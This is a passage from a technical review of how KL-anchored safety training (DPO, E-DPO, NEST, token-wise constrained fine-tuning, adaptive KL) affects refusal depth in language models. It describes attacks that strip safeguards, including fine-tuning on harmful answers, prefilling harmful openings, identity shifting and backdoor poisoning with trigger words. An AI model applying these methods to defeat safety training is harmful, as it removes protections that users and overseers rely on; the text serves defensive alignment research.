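After harmful fine-tuning, the NEST versions of all three models gave fewer harmful replies than the baselines, by two to four percentage points. Zhang and colleagues describe this as better retention, but the NEST version of Alpaca-7B lost more safety than the baseline, and the two Vicuna versions lost about the same amount. Converting the percentages to log-odds doesn't support the claim for either model. These two NEST versions ended safer because they started safer. Only the Mistral results support retention in the strict sense of losing less safety, and more than 70% of Mistral's replies were harmful by the end.

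The versions being compared differ in their training prompts as well as in naturalness, because NEST discarded 34% of the prompts for Alpaca-7B and about 11.5% for the other two models. For Alpaca-7B, the dataset's pairs were already close to the model's own way of writing, so NEST had less room to bring them closer.

An ablation on Alpaca-7B is a better-controlled test. Zhang and colleagues kept the same pool of sampled replies and the same safety threshold, and changed only how they picked the preferred reply. When they picked the safe reply that was most predictable to the model, harmful replies rose from 14.8% after DPO to 58.6% after later fine-tuning. With the least predictable safe reply, they rose from 12.9% to 65.8%. The more natural choice was slightly worse after DPO but 7 points better after fine-tuning, which matches the naturalness prediction. The result is less certain because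 the standard NEST rule gives 13.3% harmful replies after DPO here but 58.1% in the main experiment on the same model, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

The supervised experiments were larger and had no KL coefficient. Zhang and colleagues trained base models on 9,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful ones, then on 10,000 more ordinary instructions. For the NEST targets, an instruction-tuned model explained why each request was harmful and responded accordingly. Except with Mistral, the researchers first weakened that model's tendency to refuse. In the last row, the training examples placed the safe reply after a harmful opening, as Qi and colleagues' recovery examples do. Each cell gives harmful replies before and after the later fine-tuning.

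| Safe reply used in training | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 49.3% → 74.8% | 23.9% → 86.5% | 41.9% → 79.8% |
| Instruction-tuned model's usual reply | 46.5% → 63.8% | 18.3% → 73.2% | 37.7% → 68.7% |
| NEST | 28.8% → 58.7% | 10.5% → 70.1% | 35.1% → 60.6% |
| NEST after a harmful opening | 36.8% → 68.8% | 15.4% → 74.2% | 63.8% → 79.5% |

Fixed refusals ended worst among the first three rows for every model, which supports at least a weak form of the prediction. Part of NEST's lead again comes from a better start, since the usual replies lost fewer points than NEST on Qwen and Mistral. A separate test, which trained models on school maths, gives clearer evidence of retention. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 60.6% to 16.2% for the Llama model taught fixed refusals, and from 67.7% to 34.2% for the NEST version.

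The last row shows that training on recoveries left all three NEST models with more harmful replies at the end, which is the opposite of what we would expect if depth brought durability. Zhang and colleagues say that deeper training reduces the loss of safety, but a model that starts at 63.8% has less safety to lose. Their results also seem to conflict with those of Qi and colleagues, who found greater durability under harmless fine-tuning. This may be because Qi and colleagues deepened a chat model that already refused reliably, whereas the NEST models were learning to refuse for the first time.

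Zhang and colleagues measure naturalness by the original model's perplexity on the trained model's safety replies. The correlation between this perplexity and the loss of safety is 0.49 to 0.67 within each supervised setting, but only 0.28 when they pool the results, which would account for about 8% of the variation. They describe perplexity as a proxy rather than a cause.

Perplexity is also a doubtful guide to the effect of a KL penalty. Log perplexity is roughly the per-token KL from the original model plus the per-token entropy of the trained model's replies. For Llama, it was about 3.6 nats per token with fixed refusals and 1.3 with NEST. But the anchor penalises the total KL over a reply, and NEST refusals averaged 71 words, compared with 17 for fixed ones. Counting a word as a token, the total KL is at most 90 nats for a NEST refusal and 62 for a fixed one. A strong anchor might therefore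 not favour the kind of refusal that Zhang and colleagues recommend.

### Why the existing comparisons don't settle it

Zhang and colleagues used only harmless data for the later fine-tuning and leave adversarial fine-tuning to future work. A model that withstands harmless fine-tuning may still be vulnerable to the adversarial kind. Perin and colleagues tested SafeInst, a defence that mixes safety examples into the later training data. It held the ASR to between 0% and 4% on the three ordinary datasets, but the ASR still reached 57% after fine-tuning on harmful answers. SafeInst works at a different stage from NEST, so this result is only a warning that success on the easier test can mislead.

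A comparison of DPO with supervised safety training would help too, since only DPO has a reference model. Ponkshe and colleagues trained a Llama-3.2 1B model both ways, but they used 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF for DPO and safe answers from a different dataset, BeaverTails, for supervised training. Any difference in durability could come from the data, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the anchor. They also give no β for the DPO run and show its results only as graphs.

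Their figures for Llama-2-7B show that judging durability by the change in a model's harmfulness score can mislead. On a scale from 1 to 5, the released chat model went from 1.74 to 3.41 after fine-tuning on 4,000 harmful examples. A version they had trained only on safe answers went from 3.54 to 3.84. The chat model's score rose more than five times as much, but it was still the safer of the two. A sweep of β would have the same problem, because models trained with smaller coefficients would probably refuse more before the harmful fine-tuning.

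Recording the ASR throughout each attack would avoid this. A researcher could then count the steps until half the harmful requests succeed and check whether that number is proportional to 1/β, as the simplified model predicts. Repeating the sweep with stock refusals and with natural ones would test the effect of naturalness separately from that of distance. If Pollanen's tentative evidence of path dependence in DPO holds up, runs that reach the same refusal rate by different routes may differ in durability.

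### Delay and prevention

Even if the distance prediction is right, it implies only that a weaker anchor would delay the attack. In the simplified model, halving β doubles the number of attack steps, so an attack that took six would take twelve, which takes almost no extra compute. To prevent the attack, safety training would have to keep the ASR low however long the attacker trained, or make the model useless before it became harmful. The theory of the coefficient gives no reason to think a weaker anchor would do either.

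In the experiments on ordinary fine-tuning, the protections also seem to delay the loss of safety rather than prevent it. Guo and colleagues reduced the early collapse by training only a small set of added weights, or by using an optimiser designed to find flat regions, but both protections weakened with more data. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a NEST model on between 1,000 and 10,000 ordinary instructions. Harmfulness changed little at first, climbed steeply in the middle of the range and then levelled off at a higher value. Perin and colleagues measured the results in the table above at the end of each attack, so a drop from 63% to 9% could mean that the attack would have failed however long it ran or that it needed more time.

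Delaying the loss of safety is still useful when nobody is trying to remove the refusals. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents usually stops after a fixed amount of training, and a model that loses its safety more slowly may still have it when training ends. However, someone with the weights and a set of harmful answers can keep training until the model stops refusing.

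## Does it help to change the reference model used in safety training?

A reference model that recovers more often from harmful openings can deepen safety when a smaller KL coefficient can't. This is the case if the reward ignores what happens after a harmful opening, because a perfectly trained model then recovers exactly as often as its reference, whatever the coefficient.

There is little evidence that a safer reference model helps. The closest thing to a direct test changed how the reference model responds to harmful prompts and kept the rest of the training the same. Attacks succeeded somewhat less often, but the test didn't include prefilling or harmful fine-tuning. Other studies changed the starting model along with the reference model, or measured only the quality of the replies.

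### A reference that receives a safer prompt

Although Su and colleagues blame the KL term for leaving harmful replies possible, they didn't remove it. They kept the SFT model as the reference and changed the prompt it receives. When a training prompt $x$ is harmful, the reference instead scores the replies as answers to $x_s$, which is the same prompt with a prefix: "Please ensure your response adheres to community guidelines and ethical standards:". The model in training still sees the plain prompt, and harmless prompts stay as they were. The general method is E-RLHF, and its DPO version, E-DPO, minimises

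$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x_s)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x_s)}\right)\right].$$

They had GPT-3.5-Turbo rate the harmfulness of every prompt in a public preference dataset from 1 to 10, and treated those rated 6 or more as harmful. They trained two copies of the same SFT model, one with DPO and one with E-DPO, then tested both on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests with a standard set of attacks, and on the first 100 requests in AdvBench. They measured helpfulness with MT-Bench, which scores answers to ordinary questions out of 10.

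| Model | Direct requests, HarmBench | Average ASR, HarmBench | Average ASR, AdvBench | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 32.25% | 44.47% | 40.09% | 6.3 |
| DPO | 27.50% | 42.00% | 28.40% | 6.8 |
| E-DPO | 23.50% | 36.95% | 20.89% | 6.6 |

The averages cover direct requests and ten attacks. E-DPO matched or beat DPO on all of them in both sets, but scored 0.2 lower on MT-Bench.

The gain depends heavily on the wording of the prefix. Su and colleagues tried four prefixes, and the table shows the best one. The worst, worded as a request for "a responsible and ethical answer", gave 41.90% on HarmBench and 28.98% on AdvBench, almost the same as DPO. The average gain over the four prefixes is smaller, about 2.5 points on HarmBench and 3.1 on AdvBench. If Su and colleagues chose the prefix based on results on these same benchmarks, the figures in the table are somewhat too favourable.

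A general increase in caution could also explain the improvement. E-DPO reduced harmful replies by about the same amount in log-odds whether or not anyone attacked the model. The average ASR for the ten attacks, excluding direct requests, fell from 43.5% to 38.3%, and the ASR for direct requests fell from 27.5% to 23.5%. Both are drops of 0.21 in log-odds. MT-Bench is not a suitable test of whether the model also refused more harmless requests, because few of its questions sound dangerous.

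All ten attacks change the prompt and leave the model to write its own opening. They include optimised strings, rewritten requests, persuasion, and jailbreak templates that people have shared online. GCG is the most similar to prefilling, since it searches for a string that makes a chosen harmful text more probable. Its success rate on HarmBench fell from 53.0% to 47.5%. But the model may only have become harder to push into a harmful opening, and we can't infer from that what it does once it has begun one.

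Both models were also poorly protected, with more than a fifth of direct requests still succeeding after E-DPO. The experiment therefore tests whether a prefixed reference makes a weakly trained model safer. A model that already refuses nearly every direct request might gain less from a prefixed reference, or gain in a different way.

### Do near-zero probabilities matter?

Su and colleagues explain E-DPO in terms of a model's support, the set of replies to which it gives a probability above zero. In their account, the optimal model can't add replies to the reference model's support or fully remove any from it. A safety prefix would change the reference model's support by removing harmful replies and adding safe ones.

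In an actual language model, the function that turns the network's scores into probabilities never returns exactly zero, so a harmful reply stays in the reference's support with or without a prefix. Su and colleagues define a model's output for fixed decoding settings, and some settings discard improbable tokens, but the training loss uses the probabilities from before any tokens are discarded.

Even a tiny probability of a harmful reply can still matter if an attacker can sample freely. If one reply in 10,000 is harmful, the attacker will need about 10,000 attempts on average to get one. Su and colleagues make this point when they set their threshold for a successful jailbreak, but their experiments can't test it because they used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. A reply with a probability near zero never appears this way, so E-DPO's lower ASR must come from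 changes in which replies are most likely.

The size of the support matters even less under prefilling, where the attacker supplies the improbable opening.

The odds of refusing give a better explanation. At the optimum, the trained model's odds equal the reference model's odds multiplied by a factor that depends on the reward and β, so giving the reference a safer prompt raises the trained model's odds by the same proportion at every β. Suppose a prefix raises the reference's refusals from 30% to 50%, and a refusal earns 1 more unit of reward than compliance. At β = 1, the trained model's refusals then rise from 54% to 73%. At β = 0.2, they rise only from 98.4% to 99.3%, because the reward already brings refusals close to 100% without the prefix.

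The prefixed reference model makes the trained model safer only through the KL term. Su and colleagues connect this to context distillation, in which developers train a model to answer without a prefix as it would with one. E-RLHF approaches context distillation as β grows, and the prefix matters less as β shrinks. Their method therefore fits poorly with the claim that the regularisation itself is the problem. It better supports the view that strong regularisation can be useful when it holds the model to safe behaviour.

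In DPO, changing the reference's prompt also changes how strongly each preference pair affects training. Suppose a prefix increases the reference's preference for the safe reply over the harmful one by 10 nats. The model in training doesn't see the prefix, so its own preference starts 10 nats below the reference's. At β = 0.1, the pair then has a starting weight of 0.73 instead of 0.5, and the model has to shift 10 nats further for that weight to fall to the same level. Adding a fixed margin to the loss for harmful prompts would have a similar effect without any prefix. Comparing the two would show whether the content of the reference's safer behaviour matters or only the stronger training signal.

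One of the paper's ablations also fits poorly with the explanation from support. Su and colleagues added the prefix to every training prompt, including the harmless ones. The average ASR rose to 43.27% on HarmBench and 31.54% on AdvBench, worse than ordinary DPO. They conclude that only the harmful prompts should change. Yet the reference model's behavior on harmful prompts was the same in both versions. If a larger set of safe replies to those prompts were enough to make the model safer, most of the gain should have remained.

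At the exact optimum, each prompt has its own solution, so changing the reference for harmless prompts couldn't affect harmful ones. But in a real network the same weights handle both, so it can. The contrast between prefixed and plain prompts may have helped the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and adding the prefix everywhere would have removed that contrast. This is only a guess, and using a prefix everywhere doesn't always do damage. When Su and colleagues used a prefix requesting "a safe and helpful response" on every prompt, HarmBench ASR was 40.66% and the MT-Bench score was 6.9, both slightly better than with DPO.

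### Starting from a safer model

A developer can also get a safer reference by doing more supervised training before DPO. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) compared two starting points for the same preference training. One was an early instruction-tuned version of Aya 23, an 8-billion-parameter multilingual model, and the other was that model after further SFT on the preferred replies from the preference data. The training data combined about 5,500 safety pairs with 30,000 general ones, and the tests covered six languages.

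| Model | Harmful replies, judged by GPT-4 | Harmful replies, judged by people | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction-tuned model | 30.8% | 56.7% | – |
| SFT on preferred replies | 11.2% | 25.6% | 67.4% |
| DPO from the original model | 22.3% | 38.3% | 48% |
| DPO from the SFT model | 14.4% | 30.5% | 71% |

DPO from the SFT model produced fewer harmful replies and much better general answers than DPO from the original model. The human judges found about twice as many harmful replies as GPT-4 did, but both ranked the four models in the same order.

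Ordinary DPO uses the starting model as the reference, so the two normally change together, which makes it hard to tell whether the safer reference caused the improvement. The SFT model had also already trained on the preferred replies, so it received more training in total. An advantage of 8 to 10 points appeared with three mixtures, including one without safety examples, so some of the benefit may come from imitating better replies in general.

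The table also shows that a safe reference doesn't guarantee that DPO will preserve a model's safety. Starting from the SFT model, DPO raised the rate of harmful replies from 11.2% to 14.4%. Starting from the original model, it lowered the rate from 30.8% to 22.3%. Part of the gap between the two starting models remained after DPO, and the SFT model without DPO was the safest of the four.

Two further runs would separate the effect of the starting model from that of the reference. One would start from the original model and use the SFT model as the reference, and the other would do the reverse. The exact optimum depends on the reference but not on the starting model, so models trained with the same reference should end up equally safe. If the starting model still makes a difference, training has stopped short of the optimum.

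Runs in which the starting model differs from the reference need careful interpretation, because the mismatch changes the pair weights from the first step. Suppose SFT moved a typical safety pair by 10 nats towards the safe response, and β is 0.1. If the starting model and the reference are the same, the pair starts with a weight of 0.5. The weight is 0.73 if the original model trains against the SFT reference, and 0.27 if the SFT model trains against the original. The run with the safer reference would therefore get a stronger push towards safety at the start, before anchoring has any effect.

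### Keeping the starting model and changing the reference

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) ran this kind of experiment for helpfulness in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral SFT model with DPO on 64,000 general preference pairs, varying β and the reference model while keeping the starting model the same. The table below gives length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 scores, with each reference model's own score in the first row. The starting model scored 7.57.

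| β | Starting model as reference | DPO-trained version of it | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | Llama-3-70B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference's own score | 7.57 | 16.24 | 20.55 | 34.40 |
| 10 | – | 15.20 | 18.74 | 13.29 |
| 1 | – | 16.75 | 20.25 | 9.59 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 14.99 | 19.58 | 10.99 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 15.07 | 17.18 | 15.37 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 14.80 | 15.34 | 11.70 |

The models are old, but the pattern is still informative. With the usual reference, the best score was 16.25, at β = 0.01, and halving β cut the score to 12.36. With Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as the reference, the best score rose to 20.25, at β = 1, which is a hundred times as large.

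This reversal makes sense because a very strong anchor leaves the model where it began if the reference is the starting model, but pulls it towards a better model if that is the reference instead. With a large β, the DPO loss flattens out almost as soon as the model prefers the better reply by as much as the reference does, so training largely teaches the model to match the reference's preferences. This is probably why the best score, 20.25, is so close to the reference's own 20.55.

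If safety behaves the same way, a small KL coefficient would help when the reference model is less safe than the reward can make the trained model, and might hurt when the reference is already safer. Liu and colleagues didn't test safety, so this prediction still needs to be checked.

A strong reference doesn't always help. Llama-3-70B-Instruct had by far the highest score of the four, yet the Mistral model trained against it did no better than with its own starting point as the reference. The pattern was reversed for a Tulu 2 model, which is derived from Llama 2. Its best score was 10.46 with itself as the reference, 11.17 with Llama-3-70B-Instruct and 7.85 with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which was below its starting score of 8.50. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference has to resemble the model in training, perhaps through a shared architecture or similar pretraining data. If so,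 a well-protected model from another family might not work as a safer reference. However, this suggestion is based on only two main starting models, and the reported scores don't include the spread across seeds.

Removing the reference model altogether gave worse results. Liu and colleagues tested a version of the DPO loss that uses only the model's own log probabilities. Its best score was 12.84, and its replies averaged 745 tokens, compared with 359 for the best ordinary DPO run. Liu and colleagues also prove that using this loss is equivalent to maximising the reward plus a bonus for varied output. This bonus works as a KL penalty toward a reference that gives every reply the same probability, so the model is still anchored to a reference.

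They also tried the SFT model as the reference, giving it only the reply without the instruction. This setup scored 13.63. Like E-DPO, it changes the reference's input but not its weights. It hurt general quality, so changing the reference's prompt can do harm if the change removes useful information.

The token-level measurements from the coefficient sweep give more direct evidence about depth. Liu and colleagues found that as β fell, a disproportionate share of the change occurred in a small set of tokens, whose probabilities changed very sharply. Some differences reached 10 nats, a factor of about 22,000 in probability. The token that ends a reply lost the most probability on average, and replies became longer. These figures group tokens by identity and ignore position, so they can't show whether later parts of a reply changed more. They do show that a model can move much further from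 its reference through a change as narrow as when it ends a reply.

### What the reference may have lost

*Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* addresses good replies that the reference model almost never produces, whereas Su and colleagues worry about harmful replies that it can still produce. Developers often compress a model by distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate it. They then use the small model as both the starting point and the reference for preference training. Distillation tends to keep common behaviour but lose rare behaviour. The paper therefore recommends doing preference training first, while the model still has the rare behaviour, and distilling afterwards.

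This could matter for safety depth, because recovery from a harmful opening is rare. In the earlier worked example, the reference model recovered 2% of the time, and a reward of 1 for recovery raised the rate to 75% at β = 0.2. If distillation had cut the starting rate to 0.02%, the same reward and coefficient would raise it to only 3%.

However, the paper's argument for why training can't bring rare behaviour back is too strong. It says that in PPO, the KL penalty on a good reply becomes infinite as the reference model's probability for that reply approaches zero. But the model in training starts as a copy of the reference, so the penalty starts at zero. Raising the reply's probability from one in a million to one in ten brings the penalty to 1.15 units of reward at β = 0.1, which is finite but still a serious obstacle when rewards differ by about 1. The more immediate problem, which the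 paper also describes, is that the model will hardly ever sample the reply.

The paper says that DPO's gradient vanishes when the reference gives the preferred reply a very low probability. But every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, and the gradient fades later in training, sometimes too soon. If the reference favours the rejected reply by 30 nats, then by the time the model gives both replies the same probability, the pair's weight is 0.05 at β = 0.1 but 0.43 at β = 0.01.

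Liu and colleagues' measurements fit this account. Their starting model gave the preferred reply a higher probability than the rejected one in 43.5% of pairs. After DPO, the share was 49.5% at β = 0.1, 60.5% at 0.01 and 70.4% at 0.005. A smaller coefficient helped the model reverse the reference model's preferences, but β = 0.005, which reversed the most, also gave worse replies.

The experiments in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* support its recommendation in simple settings. In one, the models were mixtures of Gaussians, and the target was a single Gaussian in the true distribution. A reference with six Gaussians led to higher rewards and more stable results over 20 seeds than one with three or four, and extra training didn't close the gap. The paper found similar results with small SmolLM2 language models, which it rewarded for text that a separate target model assigned high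 probability. It measured their reward, the probability the target model assigned to their text, and how well they covered the text of a larger pretrained model, but it didn't test refusals.

These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the reference model either. The language-model test applied preference training to a 360-million-parameter model in the recommended order and to a 135-million-parameter model in the usual order, so size, starting point and reference all differed. The target model was a distilled version of the 360-million-parameter model, which may have given the recommended order an advantage. A fairer test would train the small model twice from the same starting point, once with itself as the reference and once with the larger model as the reference.

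### Updating the reference during training

Another option is to replace the reference with the current model at intervals. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) give a theoretical case for this in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*. They treat preference training as a game in which two copies of a model each try to write the reply that a judge would prefer. With a fixed reference, the KL penalty makes training converge to a different solution from that of the game without the penalty. A stronger penalty speeds up convergence but increases this error. They prove that if each round uses the previous round's solution as its reference, the solutions converge to that of the game without the penalty.

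With an ordinary reward, each round of training multiplies a reply's probability by exp(reward/β). If the trained model becomes the reference for the next round, the original probability has been multiplied by exp($n$ × reward/β) after $n$ rounds. Three rounds at β = 0.1 therefore have the same optimum as one round at β = 0.033. Updating the reference this way weakens the constraint to stay close to the original model, as lowering β does.

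This helps interpret the results of Kumar and colleagues, whose three-stage DPO method kept β at 0.1, updated the reference between stages and made models much more resistant to prefilling. Their nominal coefficient understates how far the method let the model move. The figure of 0.033 is only a rough guide to their case, since each stage used different data and probably none reached its optimum. A useful control would be to run standard DPO at β = 0.033 on the same pairs.

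One column in the table from Liu and colleagues provides a rough check of the calculation. The reference model in that column had already been trained with DPO at β = 0.01. Using it at β = 1 should change almost nothing, and the score was 16.75, close to the reference's 16.24. Using it at β = 0.01 should resemble a single run at β = 0.005, and the two scored 15.07 and 12.36, both below the best run. But the match is loose, because the score at β = 0.1 was 14.99, where theory predicts only a small change from the reference.

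If recovery earns no extra reward, the odds of recovering stay the same as under the first reference model, however many times the reference is updated. A reference from outside the run, such as a model trained on recovery examples or one with a safety prefix, can change those odds directly.

### Would a safer reference make safety deeper?

None of these experiments measured safety depth. In the multilingual comparison, a safer starting point was associated with fewer harmful replies, but the comparison doesn't show whether the reference model caused the difference. E-DPO gives some evidence of better resistance to attacks, though this might be due entirely to greater caution. The effect of either change after a reply has begun with "Sure, here is" depends on how the new reference model behaves at that point, which researchers could test before training.

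For E-DPO, researchers could give the SFT model harmful openings of 5, 10 and 40 tokens, with and without the safety prefix, and count how often it recovers. Suppose the prefix raises the recovery rate from 2% to 4%. If the reward ignores recovery, the trained model would also recover at most 4% of the time. If recovery earns 1 more unit of reward, the optimal recovery rate at β = 0.2 would be 86% with the prefix, up from 75% without it. If the prefix makes no difference after a harmful opening, E-DPO cannot directly make safety deeper, no matter how many outright refusals it adds.

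A model trained on recovery examples, like the one Qi and colleagues built, would be a more promising reference. An experiment could train the ordinary chat model with DPO, using the recovery-trained model as the reference, to test whether a reference model can pass its safety depth to the model being trained. The control would be the same training with the ordinary chat model as the reference.

The experiment should include several KL coefficients, because a smaller one could now make safety shallower. Reward models often combine helpfulness with safety, and one might score a complete harmful answer above an answer that breaks off to refuse. Suppose it scores the complete answer 0.5 higher, and the reference recovers 95% of the time. At β = 1 the optimal policy still recovers 92% of the time, but at β = 0.1 it recovers only 11%, because the weaker KL penalty lets the reward move the policy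 further from the reference.

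## Does anchoring to a safety-tuned model protect it during later fine-tuning?

Anchoring to a safety-tuned model protects its safety during later fine-tuning if whoever does the fine-tuning applies the anchor. After safety training, the safe model can serve as the reference. A larger KL coefficient then helps safety because it keeps the new model close to one that refuses harmful requests. The argument for weaker anchoring applies to safety training itself, when the reference is the model that the training is supposed to change.

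Anchoring can only preserve the reference model's existing behavior. If that model refuses at the first word but complies once its response begins with "Sure, here is", a model held close to it will do the same.

### A separate coefficient for each token

Qi and colleagues designed a fine-tuning loss that mainly constrains the first few tokens, where fine-tuning attacks change a model most. They derive it much as Rafailov and colleagues derive DPO, but one token at a time. They treat fine-tuning as a reinforcement-learning problem in which each position *t* has its own KL penalty towards the aligned model, with coefficient β_t. The optimal model has the token-by-token form given earlier, with β_t in place of β and V as the optimal model's expected reward after a token. Rearranging gives V as β_t times the log ratio of the optimal model's probability to the aligned model's, plus a constant.

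Ordinary fine-tuning data contain no rejected replies, so Qi and colleagues assume that each token in an example is better than what the aligned model would have produced on average. They model the probability of this preference as σ of the difference in V. When they substitute the log ratios, the constant cancels and a KL divergence between the two models appears inside σ. It can't be negative, so dropping it leaves a lower bound. Maximising that bound amounts to minimising

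$$-\,\mathbb{E}\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t}\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right).$$

The gradient is the same as in supervised fine-tuning, except that each token has a weight of 2/(1 + exp(β_t L)), where L is how far the token's log probability has risen above the aligned model's. The weight starts at 1 for every β_t and shrinks as L grows.

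Suppose the safe model opens its reply to a harmful request with "Sure" once in 10,000 times, and an attack has to raise that to one in two. The lead must reach 8.5 nats. If the gradient stayed constant apart from this weight, the attack would take the following amounts of training:

| β at the first token | Weight at a lead of 8.5 nats | Training needed, relative to no constraint |
|---|---|---|
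| 0.1 | 0.60 | 1.3 times |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 9 times |
| 2 | 0.00000008 | 730,000 times |

The delay here grows exponentially with β, whereas in the earlier simplified model of an attack it was only proportional to 1/β in safety training. Real delays would be shorter, because the AdamW optimiser rescales small gradients.

Unlike an ordinary KL penalty, this loss never pulls a token's probability back down. It only stops pushing the probability up once it exceeds the reference model's, so it can't reverse a large update that carries the model too far.

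### Results with a constraint on the opening

Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. In one attack, they fine-tuned the Llama-2-7B chat model on 100 harmful answers for 25 passes. Another was identity shifting, the obedience training that Perin and colleagues also used. The third was backdoor poisoning, which mixes refusals with harmful answers to requests that contain three made-up trigger words. They also fine-tuned on ordinary tasks, including summarising dialogues from the Samsum dataset. The columns headed with a single β use that coefficient at every position.

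| Fine-tuning data and measure | Before | No constraint | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 2 | Strong on first five tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, ASR | 1.5% | 88.9% | 86.2% | 7.2% | 0.5% | 4.6% |
| Identity shifting, ASR | 0% | 79.5% | 41.6% | 17.1% | 3.4% | 8.1% |
| Backdoor, ASR with trigger | 1.7% | 90.9% | 74.4% | 24.3% | 1.4% | 10.9% |
| Samsum, ASR | 1.5% | 23.4% | 3.9% | 3.5% | 2.4% | 3.2% |
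| Samsum, summary score | 25.5% | 51.7% | 51.7% | 49.8% | 42.5% | 50.1% |
| GSM8K, ASR | 1.5% | 3.3% | 4.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GSM8K, accuracy | 25.5% | 41.7% | 39.4% | 34.8% | 2.1% | 37.4% |

Raising the uniform coefficient from 0.1 to 2 cut the harmful-answer attack's success rate (ASR) from 86.2% to 0.5%. The early-token setting gave similar results on Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, where it cut the same attack's ASR from 81.6% to 1.9%.

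Concentrating the constraint on the opening gave a lower ASR in all three attacks, and slightly higher maths accuracy, than spreading it evenly at 0.5. This is good evidence that the chat model's refusals depend mostly on its first few tokens. A run with the settings reversed, weak at the opening and strong afterwards, would have tested this more directly.

The uniform setting of 2 was safest against the attacks, but maths accuracy on GSM8K fell to 2.1%, from 25.5% before any fine-tuning. If the anchor had only prevented learning, accuracy would have stayed near 25.5%. The model also learned a good deal on Samsum at the same setting. So the loss itself lowered accuracy on GSM8K, perhaps because the model picked up the style of the answers without the reasoning.

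On ordinary data, most of the apparent protection came from learning-rate warm-up rather than the constraint. The constrained runs raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps, and the unconstrained runs in the table didn't. When Qi and colleagues added the same warm-up to unconstrained training, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 23.4% to 3.8% after fine-tuning on Samsum, and from 15.4% to 3.3% after fine-tuning on a dataset of database queries. With the constraint, ASR was 3.2% on both datasets.

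Most of the harm from ordinary fine-tuning happens very early, which explains why the warm-up helps. In a separate analysis, ASR reached 22.1% after ten steps on Samsum and 25.5% after the full run of more than 600 steps. Qi and colleagues suggest that this happens because the chat model has learned to begin ordinary answers with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the training examples start with the answer itself. The mismatch produces large gradients on the opening tokens, and these gradients may also disturb the refusals.

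Warm-up alone gave no protection against fine-tuning on harmful answers, with ASR at 89.4%. But the constraint also needed the warm-up. With the constraint alone, ASR was 29.1% after fine-tuning on harmful answers and 69.6% after identity shifting. Every weight equals 1 at the start, so the first steps do as much damage as in ordinary fine-tuning, and the constrained loss can't undo it.

### Would deeper safety survive?

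These attack success rates come from requests without a prefill, so they measure whether the model still opens with a refusal, not what it does after a harmful opening. The early-token setting gives little reason to expect a refusal at that point, because β is only 0.1 from the sixth token on, and training on harmful answers teaches the model to continue the kind of text that a prefilling attack supplies.

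This matters most for a model that has learned to recover partway into a harmful answer. Suppose it gives the next harmful token a probability of 1%. Raising that to 50% increases the token's log-probability by 3.9 nats, which at β = 0.1 lowers the token's weight only to 0.81. The constraint would barely slow the loss of recovery, while the protected opening would keep the ordinary ASR low.

Qi and colleagues applied the constraint to the model they had trained on recovery examples. Fine-tuning on harmful answers raised its attack success rate (ASR) to 55.2% without the constraint and 5.2% with the constraint and warm-up. The chat model they started from reached 4.6% with the same constraint and warm-up, so combining the two methods was no better on this attack. The combination did better on identity shifting, at 3.0% against 8.1%, and slightly worse with the backdoor trigger, at 12.7% against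 10.9%. A prefilling test on the same models would show whether they can still recover after fine-tuning. If they can't, a larger β on later tokens would be the obvious remedy.

### An ordinary KL penalty, fixed or adaptive

A more familiar approach adds a KL term to the fine-tuning loss. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, minimise

$$(1-\beta)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}},$$

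and let β vary between 0.1 and 0.9 according to how risky the current training examples look. They estimate the risk in one of two ways. A simple classifier can read the reference model's internal state before it begins a reply, or another language model can judge the replies. Harmless examples then get a weak anchor and suspicious ones a strong anchor.

Researchers fine-tuned five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters for 20 passes over 300 harmful examples from HEx-PHI and compared their method with Qi and colleagues' loss.

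| Model | Before | No constraint | Qi and colleagues' loss | Adaptive KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.4% | 97.3% | 5.3% | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.3% | 96.9% | 4.3% | 3.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.0% | 96.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 96.9% | 13.7% | 5.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.7% | 96.9% | 14.0% | 9.1% |

Goel and colleagues say the older loss allows significant degradation, which is fair for the Qwen models but hardly for the others. The requests in this test also appear to be the ones used in the attack, so a comparison across five benchmarks is more useful. On those benchmarks, an average of 62.9% of replies were harmful without a constraint, 8.9% with the older loss and 6.5% with adaptive KL, which means the older loss's fixed constraint achieved most of the reduction.

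Adapting β may not have helped against the harmful-answer attack. When every example is harmful, the risk estimate should stay high and keep β near 0.9. In a separate test, Goel and colleagues fixed β at 0.9 and got an ASR of 9.3% on Qwen2.5-3B and 6.7% on Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 9.1% and 6.7% for the adaptive method. With β fixed at 0.1, ASR exceeded 89%.

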